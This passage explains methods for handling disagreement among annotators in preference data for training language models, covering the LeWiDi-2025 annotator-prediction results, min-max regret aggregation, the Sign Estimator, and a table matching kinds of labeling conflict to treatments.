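Developers can use acceptability ratings to judge how serious the disagreement is in a suspected conflict region. If both vendors accept both replies and differ only in which they rank first, the conflict is mild, and either label will do. If one vendor rejects the reply that the other prefers, the developer has to decide how to handle the conflict.

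### Predicting individual annotators

Preserved labels are more useful if a model can learn from them how particular people judge. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the Learning with Disagreements competition, which tests this on four datasets covering irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and natural language inference. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's own label.

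On the VariErr inference data, which four people labeled, the best system's error rate for individual labels was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for a baseline that always guessed the most frequent label. On the irony data, which had 506 annotators, the best system's error rate was 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. VariErr also included written explanations, which the leading systems used. Most preference pools are more like the irony data, so modeling individual annotators will probably bring modest gains.

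*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the competition's overall winner, a language model that received examples of an annotator's earlier labels. Those examples produced large gains. Adding demographic details made almost no difference, although they helped some smaller models, particularly nationality and ethnicity. All three leading systems predicted individual labels first and combined them to get the distribution, so the same annotator IDs can be used to predict both. However, every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training, so the competition offers no evidence about new users, who are the people a chatbot mostly serves.

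### Min-max regret

If one model has to serve everybody, the developer needs a rule for combining groups' preferences. Standard training already applies one, since it approximates a Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) more generally describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules.

Chidambaram and colleagues propose an explicit rule for the groups that EM-DPO finds. A group's regret is the reward it would get from the policy that suits it best, minus the reward it gets from the policy in use. Their method looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Here is an example with invented rewards for three replies to a lock-picking question:

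| Reply | Group 1 (70%) | Group 2 (30%) | Weighted average | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 | −3 | 6.1 | −3 | 5 |
| Partial help | 6 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Refuse | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 2 | 7 |

Group 1 gets a reward of 10 from its favorite reply, so its regret under partial help is 4. Group 2 gets at most 2, so its regret under partial help is 1. The largest regret under partial help is therefore 4, lower than under complying or refusing, which makes partial help the best reply by min-max regret. Complying is best by the weighted average, and refusing is best by the rule of maximizing the lowest reward, which other researchers have used.

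Maximizing the lowest reward has a technical weakness. Preference labels determine only differences between rewards, so adding 3 to all of group 2's rewards would fit the labels equally well. But partial help would then have the highest minimum reward, 4, which would change the decision. Regret would stay the same because the added constant cancels.

A language model can also choose its replies at random. If it complied three eighths of the time and gave partial help otherwise, each group's average regret would be 2.5, lower than for any fixed reply. But each user would get one reply, and deciding at random who gets lock-picking instructions would be hard to defend as a safety policy.

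To find the policy, the algorithm starts with equal weights for the groups and trains a model on their weighted labels. It then measures each group's regret and sets that group's new weight in proportion to exp(η × regret), where η is a learning rate. If two groups had regrets of 0 and 5 and η were 0.1, their new weights would be 38% and 62%.

Min-max regret favors whichever group stands to lose most. A group with 1% of the annotators counts as much as one with 99%, which protects minorities but would also protect a handful of people who had misread the instructions. The developer should correct such errors before using min-max regret. The method also favors groups that label consistently. In a Bradley-Terry model, careless labels shrink the estimated gaps between rewards, so a careless group appears to lose little under any policy.

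### The Sign Estimator

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) instead try to estimate the average reward over the whole population, without identifying any groups. They show that standard training distorts this average because it underweights people with strong preferences. For example, if responses differ in a single feature and the differences follow a standard normal distribution, someone who cares ten times as much about the feature as another person would have only about twice the influence on the result.

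Standard training on pooled labels can rank two replies in the opposite order from the annotators' average reward. Suppose half of the annotators put a weight of 0 on length and 10 on caution, while the other half put 2 on length and −2 on caution. The average weights are 1 on length and 4 on caution, so caution should matter more. But with normally distributed features, standard training learns length and caution weights in the ratio 0.24 to 0.15, so length matters more. If reply A is one unit more cautious and one unit shorter than reply B, A scores 4 − 1 = 3 points higher under the average reward, but B scores higher under the trained reward model.

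The Sign Estimator replaces the usual loss with the share of labels that the scores contradict, ignoring how large the score gaps are. In the example, half the annotators nearly always pick A and the other half pick it about 2% of the time. A therefore gets 51% of the labels, so minimizing this loss favors ranking A first. Since a count of contradictions has no useful gradient for training, the researchers replace it with a smooth curve that they gradually make steeper.

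The method provably recovers the order of the average rewards if preferences are symmetric, meaning that deviations above and below the average are equally common at every size. This holds for two equally large groups, but not for a large group with mild preferences and a small group with strong ones. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 point and 30% prefer B by 10. B is better by 2.3 points on average, but the first group chooses A 73% of the time, so A gets 0.7 × 73% = 51% of the labels. Aouad and colleagues use a case like this to criticize standard training, yet their own estimator would also pick A because it follows the majority of labels on each pair, whereas min-max regret would pick B.

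*The Sign Estimator* tests its method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how each of them would choose between responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The learned weights were 63 degrees from the true average with standard training and 41 degrees with the Sign Estimator. Disagreement with the average preference fell from about 12% to 8%. An EM method with two groups also beat standard training, but it did worse with three or five, and the Sign Estimator did best overall. The paper's 2026 version adds tests on real human feedback, where the estimator again predicted preferences more accurately than standard training and several methods that model groups.

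A developer who knows nothing about the groups in a pool could easily try the estimator, since it changes only the loss. It may need more data, because its guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels. Halving that error takes about eight times as many labels. The estimator also can't distinguish a legitimate minority from a broken column, and it averages over everyone who supplied labels, including people who followed an obsolete guideline.

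### Matching the treatment to the conflict

The cause of a disagreement is a better guide to whether to keep it than its size. A large group of annotators can be following an old guideline, and a small one can hold a view that the final product should reflect. If the developer can't tell whether a disagreement comes from taste or values, keeping the individual labels and their tags lets them decide later how to treat it. Even when the training file contains only one label per pair, the original labels can stay in a separate file.

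| Kind of conflict | Example | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline error | A script swapped the chosen and rejected columns | Restore the correct order, or remove the labels if nobody can recover it | The labels in the file do not express anybody's judgment |
| Broken rule | Annotators chose bomb-making instructions despite a written ban | Relabel under the rule, or remove the pair if both replies break it | The rule applies however many annotators disagree with it |
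| Outdated guideline | Older labels ignore factual inaccuracy, which the new guideline treats as harmful | Relabel the pairs on which the two versions conflict and keep the rest | The annotators did their job, but the target has changed |
| Taste | Some people like birthday poems to rhyme and others do not | Model it, with the user's preference as an input where possible | Neither choice is wrong, and different users can get different replies |
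| Value difference | People disagree about whether a chatbot should explain lock-picking | Preserve the individual labels; if the product needs one rule, write it and collect prescriptive labels separately | A majority vote would hide a choice that the developer has to justify |
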